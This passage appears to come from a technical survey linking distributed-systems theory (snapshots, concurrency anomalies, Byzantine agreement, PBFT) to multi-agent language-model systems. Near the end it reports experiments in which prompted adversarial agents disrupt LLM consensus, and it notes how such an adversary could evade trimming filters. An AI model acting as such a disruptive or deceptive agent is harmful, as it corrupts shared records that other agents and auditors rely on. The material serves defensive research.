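The snapshot never records a message as received without also recording it as sent. If the company saves its balance before the transfer, its marker travels ahead of the money, so the supplier saves its balance before the money arrives. If the company saves its balance after the transfer, the snapshot records the 200 euros either in the supplier's balance or as in transit.

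However, the saved state may never have existed. Suppose the TestRunner starts a snapshot between seconds 4 and 5, while its status is still "passed", and its markers reach the other two agents between seconds 8 and 9, after the Committer has merged. The snapshot records "tests passed, patch merged, nothing in transit". The group was never in this state, because the TestRunner had recorded the failure three seconds before the merge.

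The snapshot contains two events from the TestRunner, one from the Orchestrator and three from the Committer, matching the counts in the Committer's clock when it merged. The group could have passed through this state if the failure had come a little later, and no participant would have noticed any difference up to the merge. The snapshot therefore reasonably represents the information available to the Committer, but it does not reliably show the code's condition.

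Snapshots are most useful for facts that stay true once they become true. If a snapshot shows that the patch is merged or that the money has gone, that will still be true when the snapshot is finished, but "tests passed" may not be. ZipperGen's model allows messages to overtake each other, so Chandy and Lamport's method would need an addition to work there, such as numbering the messages so that the receiver can put them back in order.

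### Stale information in shared data

The failure report would have reached the Committer eventually, but when agents share files or a database, often nobody sends a message about a change, and an agent goes on using a value it read earlier. In the position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that language models make this old problem worse. A tool call may take milliseconds, but the model may deliberate for minutes between reading a file and acting on it, and other agents can change the file several times in that interval.

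*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a cluster of machines running several services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them, which would later receive a small share of live traffic. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed. Agent B read the service's version at 4.5 seconds, when it was still the bad one, and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired the three services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Its closing check listed the new copy, but agent A judged the copy to be outside its task.

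Both agents reported success, but the bad version stayed in the trial copy. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the good version. The result therefore fails serializability, a correctness test for databases that requires simultaneous work to produce the same result as doing the jobs one at a time in some order. An auditor would need both agents' reads and writes to find the fault, because neither agent's own record showed a mistake.

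Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, complained in March that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, offers definitions of five anomalies, most of them adapted from database theory:

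- Stale generation: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first then writes a result based on the old value.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to call a tool, and the tool disappears before the call.
- Causal cascade: a result stays in force although the system has undone an earlier result on which it relied.
- Tool-effect reordering: tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested.
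- Split view: two agents read different values from two copies of the same data.

To detect stale generation, Khan logs what each operation read and wrote, and when. The detector looks for a write at time $w_j$ by one agent that falls between another agent's read at $r_i$ and its write at $w_i$,

$$r_i < w_j < w_i,$$

where the new value differs from the one the other agent had read. Khan proved mechanically that the detector flags exactly the logs that fit the definition. Like the vector clock, it takes the log entries themselves on trust.

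How often the anomalies appeared depended almost entirely on how the agents shared data:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Five example workflows without shared data, 500 sessions | no stale generation |
| One example workflow with a shared workspace, 100 sessions | stale generation in 90 |
| Existing runs from MAST, a public collection of multi-agent failures, 600 runs | no stale generation |
| Letta, an agent platform, with four agents adding to one shared text | 18 of 24 additions lost |
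| LangGraph, an agent framework, with GPT-4o mini making tool calls that depend on each other, 30 turns | wrong order in 22 |

Khan, an independent researcher, says these rates don't measure how common the anomalies are in production. Many stale reads do no harm. When Khan prompted agents again with the current value, an editing agent, which wrote its text without using what it had read, changed nothing in 100 cases, but a reviewing agent changed its verdict in all 43.

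Khan's detector found no stale generation in the MAST runs that Khan could convert into logs of reads and writes, and few of those runs had the kind of shared data that would allow it. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who attribute the 36.9% of failures that MAST labels "inter-agent misalignment" to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan could convert only 48% of the public collection, so the other runs may contain stale generation. But the label alone is weak evidence that concurrency caused these failures.

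The LangGraph case matters most for anyone who relies on transcripts. The framework starts all the tool calls from one turn at the same time, and each takes effect when it finishes. In Khan's test, which used real model output and simulated tools, the fastest call took effect first, and the software sent live traffic to a database it hadn't yet created. In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript listed the results in the order of the requests rather than the order in which they took effect. Running the calls one at a time fixed the problem.

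Preventing such anomalies takes extra time or tokens. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues designed to make agents collide, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking data while an agent used it was almost no faster than having agents work one at a time. Letting agents run freely and repeating the work after a conflict used 83% more tokens than working one at a time. The team's own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which steps to redo. Its correctness was within 5% of that of agents working one at a time, and it ran 1.4 times as fast. But it depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials an agent misjudged whether a change mattered.

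### What can be merged without coordination

Agents don't always have to coordinate to end up with the same account. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") tells us when they do. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, notes that people apply the theorem far more broadly than its original proof allowed, since that proof covered only queries in one database language. He extends it to any specification that pairs inputs with permitted outputs. For the simple case of one output per input, participants can stay consistent without coordinating exactly when the function $f$ from inputs to outputs is monotone:

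$$i \preceq j \;\Rightarrow\; f(i) \preceq f(j).$$

If input $j$ contains everything in input $i$, the output for $j$ must contain everything in the output for $i$. New information may add to an earlier statement but never contradict it.

Hellerstein's example is an election with three voters. Once two ballots for the same candidate are in, anyone can announce the winner, because the third ballot can't change it. If the first two ballots are split, anyone can safely announce that there is no majority so far. But nobody can safely announce that the election ended without a majority until somebody closes the polls, because the last ballot may still arrive. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment, and the job of coordination is to enforce it.

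A set of signed events only grows, like the count of ballots received. Suppose one auditor holds events 1 and 2, and another holds 2 and 3. After exchanging what they have, both hold 1, 2 and 3, regardless of arrival order or duplicates. Once they have established that the TestRunner signed a failure report, no later event can change that. The causal order can grow in the same way. In *Decoupling Correctness from Policy*, Ren, Zhang and Cheng (2025) prove that if each event lists the events directly before it, all participants arrive at the same graph however the network delivers the events. They assume that every event eventually reaches everyone who needs it, and that agents may crash but never break the rules.

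Auditors may still disagree on a single numbered list of all events. The failure and the merge are concurrent, so one auditor may put the failure sixth and the merge seventh, and another may do the reverse. A fixed rule for ties, such as alphabetical order by agent, would help only once the set of events is final. Until then, an event that arrives late may belong in the middle of the list and change every number after it. The participants therefore need a consensus protocol to commit to positions.

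A claim that nothing else happened also needs a commitment, because one further event would refute it. The Committer's guard avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a failure has become visible to the Committer. An auditor can safely write "at clock (2, 1, 3), the Committer had received no report of a failure", which no late message will change, but it would have been wrong to write "the patch had not failed any test".

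If the company wants the stronger statement before each merge, the TestRunner has to declare that it will run no further checks on the patch. If the guard had waited for this declaration and for all earlier reports, the Committer would have learned of the failure before merging. But if the TestRunner crashes before making the declaration, the Committer can't merge. The declaration also covers only what the TestRunner does afterward, so a test run that it had already left out of its reports would stay missing.

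## Aircraft computers that must agree despite faulty members

The methods for ordering events assume that each participant's entries are correct. In the 1970s, engineers at the research institute SRI International couldn't make that assumption when they designed SIFT, a NASA-funded computer for flying aircraft. According to Lamport's *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, manufacturers could save fuel during the oil embargo by making aircraft aerodynamically unstable, but only a computer can fly such a plane, and the computer mustn't stop for even 20 milliseconds. Lamport puts the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure at $10^{-10}$ per hour, or about one failure in a million years of flight.

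The usual design had three computers, and three motors on each control surface. Any two motors could overpower the third, so two working computers would outvote a broken one. But two working computers may read the same sensor and get 10,219 and 10,220. That small difference can lead one to command a climb and the other a dive, and the broken computer then decides which command prevails.

The computers can avoid this by first telling each other their readings, so that all of them calculate from the same three numbers. This fails if the broken computer, A, sends 777 to B and 10,777 to C. B and C then calculate from different numbers, and one may again climb while the other dives. Lamport credits someone at SRI, probably John Wensley, with noticing the problem.

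A faulty computer can give others conflicting values without being malicious. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) mentions a faulty unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some computers read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport accepts that such failures are highly improbable but doubts that anyone can show they are rarer than $10^{-10}$ per hour.

### The same list on every computer

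Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, turned the aircraft problem into a general one. There are $n$ computers, at most $f$ of them are faulty, and nobody knows which. Each holds a private value, such as a sensor reading. They exchange messages in pairs, and each then draws up a list with one entry for every computer. The paper defines *interactive consistency* by two conditions:

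1. All non-faulty computers end with exactly the same list.
2. The entry for each non-faulty computer is the value that it really held.

The entry for a faulty computer may be anything, as long as it is the same on every non-faulty computer's list. The procedure doesn't have to reveal which computers are faulty.

Interactive consistency is the classical problem that comes closest to a joint account of what a group did. It keeps every participant's report under that participant's name, even when reports contradict each other, whereas ordinary consensus produces a single value and discards the rest. In the web-shop example, the four participants would all hold the list "planning agent: 40 of 40; coding agent: 40 of 40; test tool: 39 of 40; payment service: no entry". An auditor who obtained this list would see at once that the reports conflict.

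Once the lists are identical, every non-faulty computer can apply the same rule to its list and get the same result. SIFT's designers needed this so that the computers could synchronise clocks, settle on sensor readings, and agree on diagnostic test results. According to Pease and colleagues, the designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority votes would be enough.

### Why three computers can't tolerate one liar

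Suppose that A has to pass a value, 0 or 1, to B and C. Messages arrive reliably and without noticeable delay, and each receiver knows who sent them. B receives 0 from A, and C tells B that it received 1. B has to allow for two situations:

- A is working and sent 0 to both, and C is lying. The second condition then requires B to record 0.
- A is faulty and sent 0 to B but 1 to C, and C is telling the truth.

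B receives the same messages in both situations, so it must record 0 in both. In the second situation, C receives 1 from A, and B reports that A sent 0. By the same argument, C must record 1. B and C therefore have different lists even though both are working.

Further questions don't help, because A can keep giving each of them answers that match its earlier ones. Pease and colleagues prove that three computers can't achieve interactive consistency even with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to rely on that proof rather than on the short argument above, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

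The term "Byzantine fault" comes from the 1982 paper, which retells the problem as a story about generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors. In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that he took the generals from the older problem of two generals and unreliable messengers. He first planned to make them Albanian but changed the nationality after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

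Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement. Suppose a commander orders an attack for a certain time, and the loyal generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also solve the original problem, because the commander could name one o'clock to order an attack and two o'clock to order a retreat.

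The result for three extends to larger groups. If some method allowed $3f$ computers to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, three computers could each simulate a third of the group. A single faulty computer would then account for at most $f$ faulty members, and the three would have solved the problem that three can't solve. Without signatures, a group that is to tolerate $f$ faulty members therefore needs

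$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

### Four computers and one faulty one

Four computers are enough to reach agreement when one is faulty. The method for messages without signatures, which the 1982 paper calls "oral messages", takes two rounds. Every computer sends its reading to the other three in the first round, and tells them what it received in the second. Each computer then has three reports of every other computer's reading, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that appears in at least two of them, or a fixed default, here NIL, if no two match.

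Suppose that B, C and D read 10,219, 10,220 and 10,221, and that A is faulty. A sends 777 to B and D, and 10,777 to C. The reports on A's reading are then:

| Computer | Directly from A | Relayed by the other two | Entry for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 777 | 10,777 (C), 777 (D) | 777 |
| C | 10,777 | 777 (B), 777 (D) | 777 |
| D | 777 | 777 (B), 10,777 (C) | 777 |

A can also send false values in the second round, for example by reporting to C that B's reading was 5,000. But C has received 10,219 directly from B and again from D, so it records that value. B, C and D all end with the list 777, 10,219, 10,220, 10,221. If each drops the highest and lowest entries and averages the rest, all three get 10,219.5.

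B, C and D still agree if A sends each of them a different number. After they relay the numbers to one another, each has the same three numbers, no two of which match, so each records NIL.

With two faulty computers, a relayed report is less reliable, because the second liar can relay different things to different computers. The group then needs another round, in which everyone reports what it heard in the relays. In general the method takes $f+1$ rounds, and Fischer and Lynch proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer. The number of messages grows much faster than the number of rounds. In the last round alone, spreading a single value takes up to

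$$(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-f-1)$$

messages. That is 6 for four computers and one fault, 120 for seven computers and two faults, and 3,024 for ten computers and three faults.

### What signatures change

The argument against three computers depends on C being able to claim falsely that A sent 1. If A signs its messages and nobody can forge its signature, C can't make that claim. It can only pass on what A signed or stay silent.

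With three computers again, the faulty computer A signs 777 and sends it to B, then signs 10,777 and sends it to C. B and C exchange the messages they received, so each now holds two contradictory values with A's signature. Both therefore identify A as faulty and record NIL. They could also show the two messages to an outsider as proof.

With more faulty computers, one of them might withhold a signed value until the last round and then send it to only one other computer. To prevent this, each computer adds its own signature when it passes a value on, and accepts a value in round $f+1$ only if it carries $f+1$ signatures. At least one of those signers is not faulty and will already have sent the value to all the other computers. The method still takes $f+1$ rounds, but it works for any number of computers and any number of faults.

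Lamport's slides and his note on the 1980 paper give a different figure, $2f+1$ computers. The two figures seem to apply to different requirements. If two of four computers are faulty, signatures still guarantee that the other two hold the same list. But half of the list's entries may be nonsense, and the two faulty computers can block any majority at the motors. An aircraft needs at least $f+1$ working computers to outvote $f$ faulty ones, or $2f+1$ in all.

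Lamport also notes that signatures in an aircraft only have to withstand random failures, so they can be much simpler than real cryptography. Such simple signatures wouldn't be safe for agents, because a language model or someone who has taken control of it may produce a false message on purpose. Signed messages also need a serial number. Otherwise the coding agent could present the test tool's signed "40 of 40" from last week as today's result.

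### Two meanings of "authenticated"

A receiver may know who sent a message but be unable to prove it to anyone else. For oral messages, Lamport and colleagues assume only that the receiver knows who sent each message, for instance because each pair of computers has its own fixed line. For signed messages, they also assume that nobody can forge a non-faulty computer's signature and that anyone can verify it.

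Papers use "authenticated" for both signed messages and channels that identify the sender. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an "authenticator" acts as a signature and removes the $3f+1$ limit. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the $3f+1$ limit for "reliable (authenticated)" channels, which can only mean channels that identify the sender. *Authenticated Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Public-Key Cryptography* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses the word for a scheme that doesn't use public-key signatures in normal operation.

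Such schemes use message authentication codes. Two parties share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code from the message. The receiver computes the code too and checks that the two match. This is much faster than using a signature, but since the receiver also has the key, it could have written the message itself. If the planning agent's order for 200 euros carries only such a code, the payment service can be sure that the order is real, but it can't prove to an auditor that it didn't invent the order. When an agent system is described as using "authenticated messages", it therefore matters who can verify them.

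### When nobody knows how long a message may take

The aircraft methods work in rounds, so each computer has to know when it can stop waiting for messages. Lamport and colleagues assume a maximum message delay and clocks that stay close to each other. Agents that communicate over the internet have neither guarantee.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), prove that if there is no limit on how long messages and participants can take, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision while tolerating even one crash. This holds even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives exactly once, unlike in the two generals' problem, where messages can be lost. The participants only have to agree on 0 or 1, both of which must be possible outcomes. The proof shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can prevent them from ever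 deciding.

1. *The choice is open in at least one starting position.* Suppose instead that the inputs alone always fixed the outcome. Some inputs lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing the inputs one participant at a time takes us from the first kind to the second, so at some point a single participant's input makes the difference. But that participant may crash before it sends anything, and the others must then decide without knowing its input.
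2. *An open choice can stay open.* Pick any message that is waiting for delivery. The claim is that it can be delivered, perhaps after some others, without settling the outcome. If it couldn't, there would be a point where the outcome depended on whether one participant handled this message before or after another one. (If the two messages were for different participants, either order would lead to the same position.) Now let that participant pause at this point. The others can't tell whether it has crashed, so they have to decide without it, although the outcome is supposed to depend on something only it will do.
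3. *Repeat the second step for ever*, and let every participant have its turn. Every message arrives and nobody crashes, but nobody ever decides.

The theorem doesn't imply that such runs are likely. Fischer and colleagues conclude that researchers should seek more realistic assumptions about timing or accept weaker guarantees, such as reaching a decision with probability 1, which protocols can do by flipping coins. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of participants are working at the start and nobody crashes later. The impossibility therefore comes from crashes that may happen while the protocol is running.

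The usual way around the theorem is to assume partial synchrony, which means that message delays are bounded only after some unknown moment. In Lamport's description, the designer makes sure that the computers never disagree, that they decide whenever they are lucky with the network, and that they are lucky most of the time. A deadline then only determines when the group gives up on an attempt and starts another, so a deadline that is too short wastes time but doesn't cause a false entry.

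It is dangerous for a system's correctness to depend on deadlines. Castro and Liskov point out that some earlier systems expelled members that seemed too slow. An attacker could get working members expelled by delaying their messages, which is generally easier than taking control of them.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and the quorum certificate

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) combines this approach with protection against computers that send false information. Several computers, called replicas, hold copies of the same data and carry out the same requests in the same order. The protocol prevents non-faulty replicas from disagreeing, however slow the network is. It also guarantees that requests eventually get an answer, as long as message delays don't keep growing faster than time passes. A file system built this way ran only 3% slower than the standard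 one without replicas.

Suppose four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, store the record of the web-shop job, and at most one is faulty. Replica 0 is the primary, which proposes the position of each entry. The test tool sends replica 0 a signed request to enter "second run: 39 of 40".

1. *Pre-prepare.* The primary assigns the entry to position 17 and sends the others a signed message with the position and the entry's hash.
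2. *Prepare.* Each of the others checks the signatures and makes sure that it hasn't already accepted a different entry for position 17 from this primary. It then sends everyone a signed message that confirms the entry. A replica counts the entry as prepared when it has the primary's message and matching confirmations from $2f$ other replicas. With $f=1$, that makes three replicas in all.
3. *Commit.* A replica that has prepared the entry tells everyone so in another signed message. Once it holds $2f+1 = 3$ matching messages of this kind, its own included, it carries out the request as soon as it has dealt with all earlier positions.
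4. *Reply.* The test tool waits for the same answer from $f+1 = 2$ replicas, at least one of which must be working.

Now suppose that the primary is faulty, and that the coding agent has asked to enter "40 of 40". Both requests are genuine, and the primary assigns position 17 to both, telling some replicas about one and some about the other. Each entry needs three replicas behind it. Any two groups of three out of four have at least

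$$3 + 3 - 4 = 2$$

members in common. At most one of these two is faulty, so at least one is working, and a working replica never confirms two entries for the same position under the same primary. Therefore only one of the entries can get three signatures. In general, two groups of $2f+1$ out of $3f+1$ share at least $f+1$ members, which is one more than the number of faulty ones.

The replicas can't avoid the problem by waiting for all four signatures, because the faulty one may never answer. With three replicas in total they could wait for only two, and two groups of two may have just one member in common, which may be the faulty one. This is why the limit of $3f+1$ returns even with signatures once the time limits are gone:

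| What receivers can verify | Known limit on delays | No known limit on delays |
|---|---|---|
| Only who sent the message | $n \geq 3f+1$ | $n \geq 3f+1$ |
| Signatures that anyone can check | any $n$ | $n \geq 3f+1$ |

The three signed messages for one entry form a quorum certificate. An auditor with the replicas' public keys can later check that three of the four put this entry at position 17, without having watched the protocol run or trusting whoever hands over the certificate. If a second certificate has a different entry for the same position under the same primary, at least two replicas must have signed both. The auditor can then name those replicas and knows that the group had more faults than it allowed for.

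The commit step protects the entry if the group later replaces its primary. A certificate guarantees that no other entry can be prepared under the current primary, but it doesn't show whether other replicas hold one too. If only one replica held a certificate and then stopped responding, a new primary might put a different entry at position 17. Three commit messages show that at least two working replicas hold the certificate. A new primary must receive messages from three of the four replicas before it starts, so it will receive one from at least one of those two.

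An outsider can check the certificate only if the replicas use signatures. The 2002 version of the protocol, described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, replaced signatures with message authentication codes for speed. Castro and Liskov note that this version no longer relies on proving anything to a third party. Its replicas agree as reliably as before, but an auditor can no longer check the certificate.

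The protocol also requires replicas to be deterministic, so that the same requests always produce the same results. Language models are unsuitable as replicas because they often give different answers to the same prompt. They can still be clients, while four ordinary programs serve as the replicas and keep a common record of whatever the models send them.

### Agreed entries can still be false

In the aircraft example, B, C and D agree that A's reading was 777, but that number need not match any real altitude or speed. Lamport and colleagues write that if an input device is faulty, the algorithm can only guarantee that all processors use the same value from it. They recommend several separate sensors for an important measurement, but the web shop has only one test tool.

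Even a non-faulty participant's entry may be false, like the planning agent's "40 of 40", which it copied from the coding agent. The group has four members, one of them faulty, so it satisfies the $3f+1$ rule, and all the non-faulty members get the same list. If they then settle the number of passed tests by majority vote, 40 beats 39 by two votes to one. Before counting reports, an auditor has to find out where each participant got its information.

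The list also omits the first test run, because each participant contributed only one value. Castro and Liskov's protocol would record every request the replicas carried out, but it would still omit a run that nobody submitted.

The limit of $f$ faults is an assumption that no message to a replica can confirm. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they recommend giving each one a different administrator, root password, and implementation of the software. They admit that replication helps little if replicas tend to fail together, since exceeding the limit is then hardly less likely than a single fault. Separate implementations may not be enough either, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places, as a blog review also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) notes. Language models may share errors in the same way. If three of the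 four replicas run the same faulty code, which turns "39 of 40" into "40 of 40", all three will sign the false entry and the certificate will be valid.

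## Language models asked to agree on a number

The replicas in Castro and Liskov's protocol are ordinary programs. In two experiments from 2026, researchers instead used language models instructed by a prompt. The agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No number was better than another, so no agent had a reason to insist on its own.

### Bargaining without a tie-break

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, formed groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each agent starts with a random number, and every round has three steps:

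1. The agent reads a summary of the previous round, with everyone's numbers and shortened justifications.
2. It proposes a number and a justification, which go to all the others.
3. After reading the new proposals, it votes to stop or to continue.

A run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a valid consensus if all honest agents (those not instructed to disrupt) hold the same number and one of them started with it. A run that ends by vote in any other state counts as invalid, and a run that reaches the 50-round limit counts as no consensus.

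Without any adversary, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Bigger groups did worse, with 46.6% success for 4 agents and 33.3% for 16. (The paper also gives 25 runs per setting, which would make only 300 over the 12 settings, so it is unclear how many runs lie behind each percentage.)

Half of the settings used a prompt warning that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. With this warning, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long. The other prompt, as printed in the appendix, assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust each other, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as free of any reference to adversaries. Some of the difference may therefore come from this reassurance rather than from the warning.

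The team then added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced how often the groups reached a valid consensus. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

Several features of the game make timeouts likely. Honest agents are prompted to look at what most agents are proposing, but at the start there is usually no majority, and the prompt has no rule for ties. If half the group proposes 12 and the other half 30, and every agent tries to accommodate the others, the two halves may swap numbers.

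Knowing when to stop is also hard. If seven agents propose 20 and the eighth proposes 23, an agent that has read the warning can't tell whether the eighth is an adversary, which it can ignore, or an honest agent that needs another round. Adversaries can also vote to continue. If four of twelve agents are adversaries and all four vote that way, the run stops only when all eight honest agents vote to stop, so a single hesitant one can keep it going until round 50.

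Invalid results were rare, but this is only weak evidence that such groups resist manipulation. The adversaries were instructed to keep the honest agents from agreeing, and a timeout counted as a win in their prompt. They were not instructed to steer the group towards a number of their choice.

### Dropping the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game in which 15 honest agents, running on the even smaller model Llama-3.2-3B, faced a growing number of adversaries. Each agent sees only the numbers from the previous round, without justifications, and broadcasts one number. There is no vote, and the group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Some adversaries are told to pull the others towards 50, and some towards 0.

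Groups succeeded less often as the number of adversaries grew, and some failed even when they satisfied the $3f+1$ bound. That bound only guarantees that a suitable method exists, and these agents weren't following one. With six adversaries, the honest agents failed to agree in all ten trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical theory. Before an agent sees the numbers, its harness sorts them and drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest. Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and two adversaries propose 1 and 49. With $f=2$, the filter gives

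$$\underbrace{1,\ 18}_{\text{dropped}},\quad 20,\ 21,\ 22,\quad \underbrace{24,\ 49}_{\text{dropped}}.$$

The filter drops two honest numbers along with the two false ones, but it works without identifying which are false. Any number that remains, together with the $f$ numbers dropped from the bottom, makes $f+1$ numbers, and at most $f$ of these can come from adversaries. At least one honest number is therefore no higher than the one that remains. By the same argument from the top, at least one is no lower. The remaining numbers therefore stay within the honest range, whatever the adversaries propose.

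With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly 100% of trials. The harness doesn't need the exact number of adversaries, only an upper limit, $f$. When Anand and Pappas set $f$ to 6 but included only 0, 2 or 4 adversaries, all the filtered groups agreed, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of the unfiltered ones. The filter helped even with no adversaries, which suggests that a narrower list also makes the task easier for the model. In a separate test where each agent heard from only some of the others, the filter added little, because unfiltered groups already did well.

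These adversaries were easy to filter out because they went to the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter. It would do the most harm if it could also send different numbers to different agents. Suppose both adversaries in the example send 24 to one agent and 18 to another. After trimming, the first agent has 21, 22 and 24, and the second has 18, 20 and 21. If each takes the middle number, they end up with 22 and 20. Classical methods have the agents average the remaining numbers and repeat the exchange, which brings their numbers as close together as required. If all agents receive the same list, they can agree at once by taking the middle number.

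### Why the two success rates don't compare

In both experiments, all agents receive the same proposals, because Berdoz and colleagues forbid adversaries to send different messages to different agents, and Anand and Pappas have each agent broadcast a single number. Neither experiment therefore tests adversaries that send conflicting messages, the behaviour that makes the classical problem hard. The filter kept working with more adversaries than the $3f+1$ bound allows. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the weakness of their adversaries, but the shared proposals may also help explain it.

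Without adversaries or a filter, the Llama agents agreed in 60% to 90% of trials, far more often than the larger Qwen3-8B. But they had an easier task. If they all end up at 25, they succeed even if none of them started there, whereas Berdoz and colleagues would count that result as invalid. The Llama agents also don't have to notice that they have agreed. And their prompt includes an instruction to move towards the bulk of the other proposals, which gives them part of a method for reaching agreement.

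No method can guarantee the stricter form of validity when there are adversaries. Suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers, and one agent is an adversary. It can behave exactly like an honest agent that started with the same number, so the group may choose that number without any sign that something is wrong. Trimming guarantees a result within the range of the honest agents' numbers, which is the strongest guarantee possible here.

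### What stronger models change

Both experiments used models far behind those of late 2026. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on a choice between 0 and 1, without adversaries. In groups of 4 to 16, each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in every run, and Llama 4 Scout agreed in 67% of runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed in 85% of runs in these small groups but almost never in groups of 100. With only two options, however, copies of one model may choose the same one by default, without coordinating.

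*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured how agreement depends on group size. Each agent held one of two equally good opinions. One randomly chosen agent at a time saw all the others' opinions and chose again, so agents couldn't swap opinions by switching simultaneously. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku reached it in none.

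Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a group split 30 to 20, $m$ is 0.2. An agent with $\beta = 1$ then joins the majority with a probability of 60%, and one with $\beta = 4$ with a probability of 83%. Full agreement requires a $\beta$ above roughly $(\ln n)/2$, or about 2 for 50 agents. Since $\beta$ tends to fall as groups grow, most models have a size beyond which they practically never agree. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

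A much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, still fails in some networks. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose between two colours. If all of them choose the same one, those assigned that colour earn 20 pence and the rest 15; otherwise nobody earns anything. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, and six older open models in 165 of 2,160. Its results depended on who could see whom:

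| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Short paths between all agents ("small world") | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine groups of four, each linked to the next | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol follows the majority of its neighbours more consistently than most of the other models, which helps in a well-connected network. But in the network of small groups, each group can settle on its own colour, and most agents then see only neighbours who agree with them. Messages helped because agents used them to pass on what they knew about more distant agents.

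Irrelevant information can also disrupt newer models, much as the warning disrupted Qwen3-14B. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from several open model families elect a leader or vote on whom to remove. When the agents could see which family each belonged to, they split into factions by family, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. They also formed factions when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours.

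So stronger models are better at plain agreement, and the 41.6% figure applies to two small models with particular prompts. None of these four experiments included adversaries, so they don't show whether stronger models would also resist disruption.

### Whether to negotiate at all

When every agent is honest, a few lines of code solve the first game. Each harness sends its agent's starting number to all the others, and they all adopt the smallest. This takes one round, always satisfies the stricter form of validity, and needs no model calls. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues more generally that loops, branches and stopping rules need exact execution, which sampling from a model can't guarantee. Models should keep the work that needs judgement, such as interpreting text.

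A compromise is to write the rule into the prompt. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at the same moment, none can eat. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of runs. When the prompt told odd-numbered agents to start with the left fork and even-numbered ones with the right, it got stuck in none of 20 runs.

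Without such a rule, GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, while agents that moved at random got stuck in only 13%. This happens because identical models in identical positions tend to make the same move. Three rounds of discussion before each move also solved the problem for Gemini, but its agents then did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Agents may also fail to follow a rule in a prompt, so enforcing the rule in code is safer.

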